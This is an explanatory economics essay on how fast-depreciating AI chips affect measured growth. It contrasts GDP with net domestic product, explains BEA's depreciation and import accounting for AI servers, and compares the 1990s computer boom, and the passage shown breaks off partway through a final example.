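# Measuring AI-driven growth when the chips last only a few years

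## Gross output, net output and depreciation

Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and the chips inside them. Many of those chips are accelerators, built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. An accelerator may lose most of its value within three to six years, while an office building takes decades. The usual measures of economic growth include all spending on new chips but don't subtract the value that older chips lose, so some of the growth they show may not last. How much depends on how fast chips lose value, how fast spending on them is rising, and what the reader wants a growth figure for.

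Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a period. Statisticians can calculate it by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. An accelerator made in Taiwan adds to US investment, but the same amount is subtracted as an import. Investment means new buildings, machines, software and other assets used in production for more than a year. GDP is "gross" because it doesn't subtract the value of capital that wore out or became obsolete during the period.

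That loss is depreciation, the value capital loses as it ages. National accountants call a country's total depreciation "consumption of fixed capital". *Accounting for Obsolescence* (Katz 2008), written at the agency that compiles the US accounts, lists the causes as "wear and tear, obsolescence, accidental damage, and aging". GDP minus depreciation is net domestic product (NDP), and gross investment minus depreciation is net investment. Suppose a country produces 100, consumes 80 and invests 20, while its existing capital loses 14 in value. Its NDP is 86 and its net investment is 6.

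Obsolescence is the part of an asset's loss of value that occurs because something better or cheaper appears, even though the asset still works as before. It accounts for most of the loss for computers. Doms, Dunn and colleagues (2003) point out in *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* that a PC in perfect order still loses value because it becomes too slow for some tasks and cannot run the latest software. The US national accounts subtract the obsolescence that buyers could expect, though economists have disputed for decades whether any obsolescence should be subtracted.

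### The lives of a chip

People who disagree about how long AI chips last are often talking about different things. At least four meanings are in use:

- Physical life is how long a chip keeps working.
- Economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run.
- Useful life is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts.
- Service life is the number of years statisticians assume such an asset stays in use.

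In a hypothetical case, an accelerator might run for ten years, stop covering its electricity bill after seven, and be assigned a life of six years in its owner's accounts and five in the national statistics. These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. Physical life depends on engineering and workload. Economic life depends on prices, so it shortens when electricity becomes more expensive or a much more efficient chip appears, and lengthens when chips are scarce. Managers estimate the useful life for the company's accounts, while statisticians choose a service life for a whole class of equipment. Katz notes that service lives can be shorter than physical lives because owners retire assets that still work.

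These lifetimes are not depreciation rates. A chip that loses 25 percent of its remaining value each year has 42 percent of its original value after three years and 18 percent after six. It could keep working and earning a little income long after it has lost most of its value.

### Depreciation as a difference between two prices

Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff are the economists whose research from the 1980s on used assets still underlies official US depreciation rates, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hulten and Wykoff (1980), in *Economic Depreciation and the Taxation of Structures in United States Manufacturing Industries*, stress that depreciation is a price concept, and that engineering alone cannot supply it. They write q(s, t) for the price at date t of an asset that is s years old, and define depreciation as

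D(s, t) = q(s, t) − q(s + 1, t).

Depreciation is measured by comparing the prices of assets of different ages on the same date. Suppose a one-year-old accelerator sells for $20,000 today and a two-year-old accelerator of the same model sells for $15,000. Depreciation is $5,000, or 25 percent. Over the next year, a better chip comes out and lowers the price of all older ones, so the owner of the one-year-old chip now has a two-year-old chip that sells for only $12,000. Of the owner's $8,000 loss, $5,000 is depreciation. The other $3,000 is revaluation, the change over time in the price of an asset of a fixed age, because two-year-old chips sold for $15,000 a year earlier. As Doms and colleagues explain, the US accounts include only depreciation in consumption of fixed capital and record revaluation in a separate account.

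Separating the two is harder than the example suggests. We can usually observe the total loss, but the split depends on how much better the new models are. Doms and colleagues imagine a PC that always costs $1,000 new and loses 45 percent of its value with each year of use, while each year's model is 25 percent more powerful than the last. They treat the improvement as a 25 percent fall in the quality-adjusted price, the price of a fixed amount of performance, and count the remaining 20 percent as depreciation. Those figures are approximate. Strictly, getting 1.25 times the performance for the same $1,000 is a price fall of 20 percent, which implies depreciation of 31 percent (0.55 divided by 0.80 is 0.69).

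The owner is $450 poorer either way, but the amount subtracted from GDP differs by half. A depreciation rate for chips therefore means little without the price index used with it. If statisticians miss some of the improvement in new chips, their index falls too slowly, and they need a higher depreciation rate to account for the same observed loss.

### Why net product indicates what a country can keep consuming

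People value investment for the consumption it will make possible later, so a single year's output is an awkward guide to welfare. Paul Samuelson argued in 1961 that only a measure of wealth would be adequate. Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, replied that in principle net product contains the same information as wealth.

Weitzman (2016) later gave a short version of the argument in *Some Theoretical Connections Among Wealth, Income, Sustainability, and Accounting*. Let C be consumption, I net investment, p the price of a unit of capital in terms of consumption, and r the rate of return. Let W be wealth, defined as the present value of all consumption from now on.

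1. Wealth behaves like a bank balance. It grows by the interest on it and shrinks by what people consume, so its change over time is rW − C.
2. Wealth can also change only because the capital stock changes. In a competitive economy whose investors foresee the future correctly, the price of a unit of capital equals the present value of the extra consumption it will bring. The change in wealth is therefore pI.
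3. Setting the two expressions equal gives rW = C + pI.

The right-hand side is net product. The left-hand side is what Weitzman calls "sustainable-equivalent consumption", the constant amount of consumption that, if it continued forever, would be worth as much as the consumption path the economy will actually follow. In the country with consumption of 80 and net investment of 6, net product is 86. At a return of 5 percent, wealth is 86/0.05 = 1,720, which is also the value of consuming 86 a year forever. The GDP figure of 100 does not measure sustainable-equivalent consumption, because 14 of it only offsets depreciation.

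Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, gives a simple explanation of why this works. If net investment is zero, the capital stock and output stay constant, and people can keep consuming all of net product. For consumption to rise later, the capital stock has to grow now, and net investment measures that growth.

Weitzman calls his own assumptions "heroic". He assumes one consumption good, a constant rate of return, competitive markets and investors with perfect foresight. He also assumes that the accounts include every form of capital, including skills, research knowledge and natural resources, and that no technical progress comes from outside them. Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *The Weitzman Foundation of NNP with Non-constant Interest Rates* (1994) finds that when interest rates vary, net product must be adjusted for capital gains and for the changes in interest rates. *On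 the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable* (Weitzman and Löfgren, 1997) extends the framework to technical progress that makes labor more productive.

For AI chips, the assumption about foresight is probably the most fragile. Net investment values an accelerator at its price, which assumes that buyers have correctly forecast what the chip will contribute. If they are too optimistic, net investment overstates the lasting gain even when statisticians have the depreciation rate right. The assumption of complete accounts fails in the opposite direction. Companies that learn to use AI well gain a durable asset, but net product leaves it out if the accounts don't record it as investment. Outside technical progress has a similar effect. *Productivity versus welfare* (Oulton, 2002) shows that such progress makes the level of net product fall short of the return on wealth,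 although its growth rate remains correct as long as progress and interest rates are steady. They are unlikely to be steady during an investment boom, so it seems safest to treat NDP as a better guide than GDP to sustainable consumption, but not as a measurement of it.

Weitzman's net product values investment in units of consumption, while official real NDP, Oulton notes, values investment goods in their own units. Suppose net investment in chips doubles in number while the price of a chip halves and consumer prices stay the same. Real net investment in chips doubles under the official method but doesn't change under Weitzman's, because it is still worth the same amount of consumption. Oulton therefore calls official NDP a "hybrid", neither quite a measure of output nor quite one of welfare.

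### What GDP is still right for

Gross figures are the right ones for estimating how many jobs AI spending supports, how much demand it adds, or whether the economy is close to capacity. A technician who replaces a failed accelerator works the same hours for the same pay as one who installs an additional accelerator, and the factory needs the same machines to make either chip. Subtracting depreciation would leave out the work of making and installing replacements.

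The same holds for productivity. In Oulton's example of a bakery, better baking methods raise the output of all the loaves, including those whose sale pays for wear on the ovens, and it is hard to say what "bread net of oven depreciation" would be. He concludes that GDP measures output and a form of NDP measures welfare. On that view, GDP growth during a chip boom is correct as a measure of output, but it is a mistake to read it as growth in what the country can consume from then on.

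International statisticians have moved toward giving both GDP and NDP prominence. In its recommendations for the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the worldwide standard, the UN's Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2023) proposed the growth of real NDP as the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", for use alongside GDP growth. Its version of NDP also subtracts the depletion of natural resources. One practical reason GDP has kept its place is that chip sales are invoiced, whereas statisticians have to estimate depreciation from assumed lives and whatever used prices they can find. In *Promoting the production and application of Net instead of Gross product, income* (2023), the working group saw a need for more reliable net estimates.

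### How much of gross investment is net

The gap between gross and net investment follows from the rule by which capital accumulates. Let K be the stock of chips at the start of a year, d the share of its value that the stock loses during the year, and g the rate at which the stock grows. Companies must buy dK just to replace what they lose, and a further gK to make the stock grow. Gross investment is (g + d)K and net investment is gK, so

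net investment / gross investment = g/(g + d).

At a depreciation rate of d = 0.25, a chip stock growing by 50 percent a year has net investment equal to 0.50/0.75, or two thirds, of gross investment. If the stock grows by 5 percent a year, the share is 0.05/0.30, or one sixth. The chips lose value at the same rate in both cases. During the boom, most purchases add to the stock, because the stock that needs replacing is still small relative to new orders. Once growth slows, most purchases are replacements.

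This happens once spending stops rising, even if the boom doesn't end in a crash. The table shows a hypothetical stock of chips, in billions of dollars at constant prices, whose owners spend $75 billion every year.

| Year | Stock at start | Gross investment | Depreciation | Net investment | Net as share of gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 150 | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 50% |
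| 3 | 187.5 | 75 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 38% |
| 4 | 215.6 | 75 | 53.9 | 21.1 | 28% |
| 5 | 236.7 | 75 | 59.2 | 15.8 | 21% |

Net investment falls by a quarter each year even though gross investment stays constant. The stock rises toward $300 billion, the level at which depreciation equals the full $75 billion of gross investment and net investment is zero. According to Katz, any asset ends up at this point if investment is constant and quality doesn't change. The boom leaves a stock three times its original size, but maintaining it costs $75 billion a year, as much as building it did.

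The formula is also sensitive to the depreciation rate, d. If chips lose 40 percent of their value a year instead of 25 percent, net investment is 56 percent of gross investment even when the stock grows by 50 percent a year, and 11 percent when it grows by 5 percent a year.

### When NDP grows more slowly than GDP

A large gap between the levels of GDP and NDP does not by itself produce a gap between their growth rates. Let x be depreciation as a share of GDP, so that NDP = (1 − x) × GDP. If x is constant, NDP is a fixed fraction of GDP and the two grow at the same rate, whether that fraction is 90 percent or 60. NDP grows more slowly only while x is rising. (This holds exactly when the same price index deflates both.)

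Suppose depreciation rises from 14 to 16 percent of GDP over four years. NDP then falls from 86 to 84 percent of GDP. This is a 2.3 percent decline in the ratio, so NDP grows about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP. If GDP grows by 2.5 percent a year, NDP grows by about 1.9 percent. If depreciation then stays at 16 percent of GDP, NDP grows at the same rate as GDP again but remains at 84 percent of it.

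In an economy with a GDP of $30 trillion, two percent of GDP is $600 billion a year. At a depreciation rate of 25 percent, accelerators could add that much depreciation only if their stock grew by about $2.4 trillion within the four years, beyond any growth in line with GDP. Smaller booms have proportionally smaller effects, and a fall in depreciation elsewhere in the economy can offset them.

In the table, depreciation more than doubles between the first year and the fifth while chip purchases stay flat. Over those years, chip spending adds nothing to GDP growth, and rising depreciation subtracts from NDP growth. During the boom, depreciation also rises, but gross investment rises by more, so NDP growth can look healthy.

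### What a chip has to earn

Short-lived capital has to pay for itself quickly. Its user cost, the amount it must earn each year per dollar of its value, is the required return plus the depreciation rate. If investors require 8 percent and accelerators depreciate by 25 percent a year, the user cost is 33 cents per dollar. A company with $1 million of accelerators then needs to earn $330,000 a year from them after paying for electricity and staff. In Hulten and Wykoff's main estimates, office buildings depreciate by about 3 percent a year, so $1 million of offices needs to earn only about $110,000 a year at the same required return.

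If both assets earn exactly their user cost, the accelerators contribute three times as much to GDP as the offices do. But both contribute $80,000 to NDP, because $250,000 of the accelerators' earnings only offsets their loss of value, compared with $30,000 of the offices' earnings. Oulton similarly concludes that accumulating computers is likely to add less to the growth of net product than to that of GDP.

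The simple sum r + d assumes that the price of new chips stays constant. When the price falls, the owner also has to recover the revaluation loss, which Doms and colleagues include in their formula for user cost. If prices fell by 10 percent a year, the accelerators in the example would have to earn 43 cents on the dollar. User cost is the minimum that chips must earn to cover their costs, and they may earn much more than that or fall short. Any earnings above user cost add as much to NDP as to GDP.

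## How the US national accounts record an AI server

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, has no separate line for AI hardware. It counts accelerators as parts of computers. When a data-center owner buys a server, BEA adds the price to private investment under "computers and peripheral equipment", as Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

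If a US cloud company pays $100,000 for a server built in Mexico around chips from Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $100,000 and GDP doesn't change. BEA counts all investment spending, wherever the goods were made, then subtracts imports to remove what wasn't produced in the United States. GDP still includes the American work around the server, such as installing it and constructing the building that houses it.

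Imports cancelled most of the AI buildout's contribution to US growth in late 2025. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports Federal Reserve economists' estimates of about 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after. So the simplest version of the worry about chips, that each purchase inflates GDP by its full price, is mostly wrong for the United States, though it holds for the parts of a data center that Americans make.

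### Nvidia's missing export

Some of the value of an imported server is created in the United States, where Nvidia designs its chips. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that BEA subtracts this value as an import without adding it as an export. In its example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker charges an American data center $50,000 for the chip inside a finished server.

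| | What the accounts should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's design work) | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

The accounts miss the export because the chip doesn't cross the US border when Nvidia sells it, so no customs form records the sale. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also doesn't pay Nvidia for the design, a payment that would count as an export of intellectual property. BEA has a category for goods that Americans buy and resell abroad, but it covers only goods resold in the same condition, and contractors test and package Nvidia's chips before resale. When Epoch AI asked BEA about this, the agency replied that customs documents don't include the information and that it isn't available from other sources.

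Epoch AI estimates that measured GDP growth has been about 0.3 percentage points a year too low, using Nvidia's US operating income as a stand-in for the missing value. The estimate depends on how much of that income reflects work done in the United States, but the gap itself looks real. Carpinelli and colleagues mention the same possibility in a footnote. Gross domestic income, which measures the same output by adding up wages, profits and taxes, does include Nvidia's profits, but it has other errors and was 0.9 percent lower than GDP in early 2026. The missing export makes measured growth too low, which counts against the view that chips make growth look better than it is.

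### Chips bought separately

GDP may also undercount chips that companies buy separately. According to a March 2025 Goldman Sachs research note, excerpted in Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs* (2025), BEA treats semiconductors as intermediate inputs, meaning things that producers use up in making something else. This made sense when nearly every chip went into a product for resale. Fortune (2025), citing a later Goldman note, reports that a semiconductor is counted in GDP only when somebody buys the product that contains it, such as a laptop.

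If a data-center owner buys $40,000 of imported accelerators and installs them itself, BEA subtracts the import but records no investment to offset it, so GDP is $40,000 too low. The chips also never enter the capital stock, so BEA never subtracts their depreciation. As a result, NDP is too low in the year of purchase and too high in the years after, as if the chips had been written off completely on the day they were bought.

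Goldman's economists thought BEA's methods might understate the effect of AI investment on real GDP by around $100 billion, a figure that also covers cloud services used to build AI models. They expected the understatement to shrink as spending moved toward servers and networking equipment, which BEA does record as investment. That seems to have happened at least partly, since Epoch AI puts recorded investment in computing equipment at roughly $400 billion a year, nearly triple its 2023 level. It is unclear how many accelerators still arrive outside a server.

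### Converting dollars into quantities

BEA calculates real investment by dividing spending by a quality-adjusted price index. If next year's server costs the same as this year's but does twice the work, the same spending counts as twice as much real investment.

Statisticians often estimate such indexes with a hedonic regression, which relates the prices of many models to their features to estimate what buyers pay for each feature. Doms and colleagues applied this method to nearly 13,000 prices of used PCs from 1985 to 2002, using processor speed, memory, disk size and brand as the features. They found that the price of a PC of fixed quality fell by 32.7 percent a year, compared with 21.5 percent in BEA's index. They also cite an estimate of 15 to 20 percent by the economist Ariel Pakes.

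These gaps compound, so after five years the price of a given amount of computing is 30 percent of its starting level by BEA's index and 14 percent by the other. The same spending therefore counts as more than twice as much real investment on the second measure. PC prices are easier to measure than AI server prices because PCs have many sellers and published prices. For AI servers, Carpinelli and colleagues note that chip costs have risen fast, performance per dollar changes enormously between models, and large buyers have confidential long-term contracts. They don't estimate the size of the resulting error.

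An error in the price index has less effect on real GDP when it affects investment and imports equally. If BEA misses half of the improvement in an imported server, it understates real investment and real imports by the same amount, and the two still cancel. They stop canceling when the two price indexes differ. Suppose the investment index shows server prices falling 20 percent and the import index shows them falling 10 percent. Then $100,000 of spending on imported servers counts as $125,000 of real investment but only about $111,000 of real imports, so measured real GDP rises by about $14,000 even though US production has not increased.

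### How BEA calculates depreciation

Once the server is in the capital stock, BEA has to estimate how much value it loses each year. For most assets it assumes a geometric pattern, in which the asset loses the same percentage of its remaining value every year. BEA calculates that percentage as

rate = R/T,

where T is the service life in years and R is the declining-balance multiple. An asset that lost its value evenly over T years would lose 1/T of its original price each year. R says how many times faster than that the asset loses value at the start. These examples come from a BEA table of about 2012:

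| Asset | R | T (years) | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepackaged software | 1.65 | 3 | 55% |
| Custom software | 1.65 | 5 | 33% |
| Communications equipment, most industries | 1.65 | 15 | 11% |
| Electrical transmission and distribution equipment | 1.65 | 33 | 5% |
| Office buildings | 0.89 | 36 | 2.5% |

The figure 1.65 keeps appearing because it is a default. Hulten and Wykoff had good resale data for only some assets, such as tractors, trucks, machine tools and office buildings. The equipment in this group made up 55 percent of equipment spending in 1977. Where they had no data, they used an average multiple of 1.65 for equipment and 0.91 for nonresidential structures. The service lives of most equipment come from Treasury studies of the 1970s to the 1990s. BEA set the lives for software by its own judgment in 1999. It acknowledges that service lives should change with technology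 and business conditions, but says it lacks the data to change them for most assets.

BEA applies the full depreciation rate to the stock at the start of the year and half the rate to that year's purchases, because it assumes companies buy throughout the year. At a rate of 34 percent, a $100,000 server loses $17,000 in its first calendar year. In the second year it loses 34 percent of the remaining $83,000, or about $28,000. BEA calculates depreciation in constant prices and then converts it to current prices. When servers become more expensive, depreciation on old servers also rises in dollar terms, because replacing what has worn out or become obsolete would cost more.

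### The rate for computers

In the BEA table, the row for computers and peripheral equipment has no numbers. BEA instead bases their depreciation on evidence from used prices, according to a note. The table has no class for servers or accelerators.

BEA's evidence on depreciation is old, and none of it concerns AI servers. Its first source was Oliner (1993), *Constant-Quality Price Change, Depreciation, and Retirement of Mainframe Computers*. For PCs, BEA later used a schedule from a 1999 appraisal of a large aerospace firm's property in Los Angeles County. The schedule implied that PCs lost about 39 percent of their value a year, but Doms and colleagues point out that it wrongly included revaluation. In December 2003, BEA replaced it with their estimate of 34 percent, which excluded machines priced above $10,000 because those were probably servers.

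A depreciation rate of 34 percent corresponds to a service life of a little under five years at the default multiple. However, Statistics Canada lists an implicit BEA rate of 50 percent for computers as a whole, alongside its own rate of 47 percent. So anyone who applies "the BEA rate" to AI servers is choosing from a range of about 34 to 50 percent.

The 34 percent rate also depends on the price index used. Doms and colleagues found that PCs depreciated by an average of 22 percent a year when they estimated the price trend from their own data, and by about 34 percent when they used BEA's index, which fell more slowly. Even if AI servers lose value exactly as PCs did, 34 percent is too low if BEA's server index misses more of the quality improvement than its PC index did, and too high if it misses less.

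To illustrate how much this uncertainty matters, suppose computer investment is $400 billion a year and the stock is growing by 50 percent a year. Under the accumulation rule, depreciation is d/(g + d) of gross investment, where d is the depreciation rate and g is the growth rate of the stock. Depreciation is then $162 billion at a rate of 34 percent and $200 billion at 50 percent. The difference of $38 billion is a little over 0.1 percent of a $30 trillion GDP. If the stock grows by only 5 percent a year, the difference shrinks to about $15 billion, because a faster depreciation rate also leaves a smaller stock to depreciate. Doms and colleagues made the same point about the 2003 change, which they expected to have little effect on total depreciation of PCs.

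How depreciation is spread over time may matter as much as its average rate. In BEA's schedule from the 1990s, *Table B.—Depreciation Schedules for Autos, Computers, and Computer Peripherals*, mainframes lose value slowly at first.

| Age | Mainframe installed 1980–94 | Geometric, 34% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% of value left | 66% |
| 3 years | 49% | 29% |
| 5 years | 17% | 13% |

Doms and colleagues also found that PCs lost little value from aging in their first year, but BEA had no time to consider a non-geometric pattern for the 2003 revision. During a boom most servers are young. If accelerators age as mainframes did, a geometric rate subtracts too much from NDP in the early years and too little later.

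### The server's services in later years

An imported server starts to raise GDP when somebody pays for what it does. Carpinelli and colleagues trace several routes:

- A consumer buys a chatbot subscription, which is consumption.
- A government department runs its models on a commercial cloud, which is government spending.
- A foreign firm rents capacity in a US data center, which is an export.
- An AI company rents capacity to train a new model, which counts as investment in research and development.

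A car manufacturer's spending on AI is an intermediate input. It affects GDP only by changing how many cars the company makes or what they cost to produce. There are no data on how computing services divide between final buyers and other businesses. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share currently goes to final buyers, because few firms outside the AI industry use these services much yet.

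The next table covers the $100,000 server over five years, in thousands of dollars at constant prices. The service revenues are hypothetical and come entirely from final buyers. The server depreciates by 34 percent a year.

| Year | Investment minus imports | Services sold | Effect on GDP | Depreciation | Effect on NDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 28.2 | 16.8 |
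| 3 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Total | 0 | 139 | 139 | 84.2 | 54.8 |

The gap between GDP and NDP appears after the purchase. The server adds $139,000 to GDP, but about $84,000 of that only makes up for the server's own loss of value. If the server were American-made, GDP and NDP would both be $100,000 higher in the first year and unchanged in later years. A country that imports its chips therefore sees little GDP growth from buying them. Its GDP rises later from services, and in this example more than half of that rise is depreciation. If the server stood idle, it would add nothing to GDP and reduce NDP by the full amount of depreciation.

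### Why company accounting drops out

This calculation does not use the depreciation that the server's owner reports. BEA starts from companies' depreciation figures when it estimates profits, but then replaces them using the capital consumption adjustment. BEA's *Glossary* defines this adjustment as converting depreciation at historical cost, such as the amounts on tax returns, into depreciation at current cost with consistent service lives.

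Suppose a company earns $100,000 from a server before depreciation, and BEA estimates depreciation at $34,000. If tax law lets the company deduct $60,000, its taxable profit is $40,000. BEA adds back the $26,000 difference between the deduction and its own estimate to get a profit of $66,000. If the deduction were only $20,000, taxable profit would be $80,000, and BEA would subtract $14,000 to get the same $66,000. BEA describes the same offset for "bonus" depreciation, a tax provision that lets companies deduct more of an asset's cost early.

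When a cloud company extends the useful life of its servers from five years to six, its reported profit rises, but GDP and NDP stay the same because BEA applies its own depreciation rate. They could change if the company then bought more servers. This protects the national figures from optimistic accounting, but it also means they don't respond when a company has a good reason to change its estimate. If accelerators last longer than older computers, or lose value sooner, BEA's depreciation figures will be wrong until it revises the rate.

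### The 2025 System of National Accounts

According to *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025), the 2025 System of National Accounts now lists AI as a distinct type of software and recommends recording data as an asset. Because companies rarely sell the data they collect, statisticians are to value it by adding up the costs of producing it: labor, purchased inputs, depreciation of the equipment used and, for businesses, a mark-up for expected profit.

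Because those costs include depreciation, an AI server's loss of value can add to GDP. Suppose a company uses a server for a year to build a dataset, and the server loses $28,000 in value. That $28,000 becomes part of the value of the dataset, and so part of gross investment and GDP. In NDP, the server's depreciation cancels the $28,000, but the mark-up and the other costs remain until the dataset itself loses value. The rate at which a dataset or a trained model loses value is even harder to observe than a chip's, because there are few resale prices. Coyle and Poquiz list depreciation and price indexes among the acknowledged difficulties of valuing AI.

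Depreciation rates would become far more visible if countries gave real NDP growth the prominence that the working group proposed. The United States may take a long time to follow the standard in full. The previous international guidelines already called for counting sales like Nvidia's as exports, but Epoch AI notes that BEA said in 2014 that it had no plans to change its core accounts to do so. The data were hard to collect, and critics had objected that counting goods made overseas as US exports would undercut efforts to promote domestic manufacturing.

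## The computer boom of the 1990s

Economists had a similar argument when American companies were buying computers in the 1990s. Businesses' real spending on computing equipment grew by an average of 44 percent a year from 1992 to 1998, according to *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (Whelan, 2002). *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?* (1998) reported that spending on computers and software together grew 26 percent a year over the longer period from 1982 to 1996, ten times as fast as the whole economy.

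Falling prices account for much of this growth. Left Business Observer's *Where's the payoff?* (1997) reports that the official quality-adjusted price of computers fell by an average of 16 percent a year from 1965 to 1997. Prices began falling faster in 1995, when competition led chipmakers to release new generations of chips every two years instead of three, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*. If prices fell by 20 percent a year, companies could increase real investment by 44 percent a year while spending only 15 percent more. In dollars, computers remained a small part of the economy. Whelan finds that the computer industry's output stayed at around 1.5 percent of business output from 1983, rising slightly in the late 1990s.

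### Why heavy investment added little to growth

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, asked why computers had contributed so little to measured growth after companies had spent billions of dollars on them. They attributed this to computers' small share of the capital stock, which they put at 2 percent. A type of capital adds to output growth roughly its share of total income multiplied by the growth rate of its stock. If computers earn 1 percent of all income and their stock grows by 20 percent a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth. Triplett (1998), a former chief economist of BEA, reports in his survey *The Solow Productivity Paradox* that Oliner and Sichel's estimate was about that size. Even when they assumed unusually high returns on computers, the contribution rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

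Computers became obsolete quickly, which kept the stock of them small. Triplett notes that their share of the capital stock was much lower than their share of investment because they are so short-lived. A company that spends $1 million a year on computers and keeps each one for four years never owns more than four years' purchases. If it spent the same amount on offices, its stock of offices would keep growing for decades.

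Fast depreciation also reduces the share of a computer's earnings that counts toward net product. Oulton measured this using later figures from Oliner and Sichel. He multiplied the growth in computers per hour worked by computers' share of income, before and after subtracting depreciation. On the gross measure, computers added 0.23 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour in 1990–95 and 0.61 in 1996–99. On the net measure, they added 0.12 and 0.43, which is about half as much in the first period and 30 percent less in the second. Even the net figures overstate the contribution, because computers also had to earn enough to cover the fall in their price, which the national accounts treat as revaluation rather than depreciation.

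### The case for net product

In September 2001, Bernstein and Baker, in *On net, the economy is in recession*, pointed out that US real GDP had grown by 1.2 percent over the past year while real NDP had fallen by 0.1 percent. Baker (2001), in *The New Economy Goes Bust*, then compared the two measures over five decades. These are some of the average annual growth rates, in percent:

| Period | GDP | NDP | Gap |
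|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 4.37 | 4.36 | 0.01 |
| 1969–80 | 3.25 | 3.13 | 0.12 |
| 1980–90 | 2.94 | 2.74 | 0.20 |
| 1990–95 | 2.42 | 2.21 | 0.21 |
| 1995–2001 | 3.78 | 3.32 | 0.46 |

Baker argued that spending to replace obsolete equipment is necessary to maintain output but makes nobody better off. GDP grew half a percentage point a year faster in the late 1990s than in the 1970s, but NDP grew only 0.2 points faster.

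Baker also wrote that "much of the acceleration in growth" in the late 1990s came from depreciation, but by his own figures its share was less than a fifth. Between the first and second halves of the decade, GDP growth rose by 1.36 percentage points and NDP growth by 1.11, so depreciation accounts for the remaining 0.25 points.

Baker (2002) repeated the argument in a magazine article, *Is the New Economy Wearing Out?*, and noted that businesses usually treat such deterioration as an expense. Spant (2003) argued more broadly, in *Why Net Domestic Product Should Replace Gross Domestic Product as a Measure*, that NDP should be the main growth measure wherever the concern is welfare. Spant, who worked for a Swedish confederation of trade unions, was interested in how much real wages and profits could rise. Depreciation had become a larger share of GDP in most rich countries, and a country that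 wants to maintain its capital cannot pay that share out as wages or profits.

International standards partly supported this view. The 2008 System of National Accounts already said that value added should in principle exclude depreciation, according to United Nations guidance on gross and net measures.

### How large the gap was

Oulton's yearly figures show when the gap appeared. The last column is Weitzman's version of NDP, which adjusts all of net product for inflation using consumer prices. The last row comes from Bernstein and Baker. All figures are growth rates in percent.

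| Year | GDP | Official NDP | Gap | Weitzman's NDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.63 | 2.66 | −0.03 | 2.61 |
| 1996 | 3.51 | 3.34 | 0.17 | 3.40 |
| 1997 | 4.34 | 4.15 | 0.19 | 4.41 |
| 1998 | 4.19 | 3.85 | 0.34 | 4.33 |
| 1999 | 4.00 | 3.55 | 0.45 | 3.52 |
| 2000 | 4.07 | 3.74 | 0.33 | 3.51 |
| Year to mid-2001 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.3 | – |

For 1995–2000, Oulton's average gap between GDP and official NDP is 0.29 percentage points, well below Baker's 0.46. The difference comes mostly from the final year of Baker's period. Over his five and a half years, the gap adds up to about 2.5 points, of which 1.3 arose in the year to mid-2001. The other 1.2 points average 0.27 a year, close to Oulton's figure. So about half of Baker's gap arose once the boom was ending, when investment had slowed but companies still owned a large stock of computers that was losing value.

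Oulton also checked whether depreciation was taking a larger share of US output. Measured in current prices, the share stayed flat through the 1990s. It is the product of two ratios:

depreciation / GDP = (depreciation / capital stock) × (capital stock / GDP).

The depreciation rate rose, as Baker and Spant would have expected, because companies were buying more short-lived equipment. But the capital stock shrank relative to GDP. Buildings and other structures make up much of the stock, and private structures grew by only 2 percent a year in 1995–2000, while GDP grew by 4 percent. Computer depreciation was also too small to change the total much, at $60 billion in 2000, or 0.6 percent of GDP. A different boom might not have the same offset, especially if it involved a lot of construction as well as equipment.

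If depreciation's share was flat, GDP and NDP must have grown at about the same rate in current dollars. Real NDP grew more slowly because its prices rose faster. Equipment was getting cheaper, and it makes up more of GDP than of NDP. Private depreciation grew by 6.7 percent a year in real terms, much faster than GDP, but the price of the depreciating capital fell relative to other prices. Depreciation therefore rose as a share of output at constant prices but held steady at current prices, which seem better for judging how much of its income a country has to set aside to maintain its capital.

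The boom looks better still on Weitzman's measure, which grew faster than GDP in 1997 and 1998 and accelerated almost as much as GDP between the two halves of the decade (1.66 percentage points, compared with 1.67). Oulton concluded that GDP had given a fair picture of the improvement in living standards, even though a net measure is better in principle. One reason is that private net investment grew by 12.3 percent a year in 1995–2000, compared with 8.8 percent for gross investment. Net investment usually grows faster than gross investment as a boom builds and falls faster when it ends. Oulton's data stop in 2000, so they cover only the favorable part of the cycle.

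### An obsolete computer still computes

Baker and Spant count obsolescence as a loss. The main reply is that an old computer can do as much work as when it was new. *Computers And Growth* describes a model by Oliner that assumes computers keep their full capacity until their owners retire them.

Suppose an accelerator costs $48,000 and does 100 units of work an hour. A year later, the same $48,000 buys a new chip that does 200 units, so the price of a unit of speed has halved from $480 to $240. The old chip is as fast as ever. If running costs are ignored, it now sells for $24,000, because that is what 100 units of speed cost new. Statisticians could record this in two ways:

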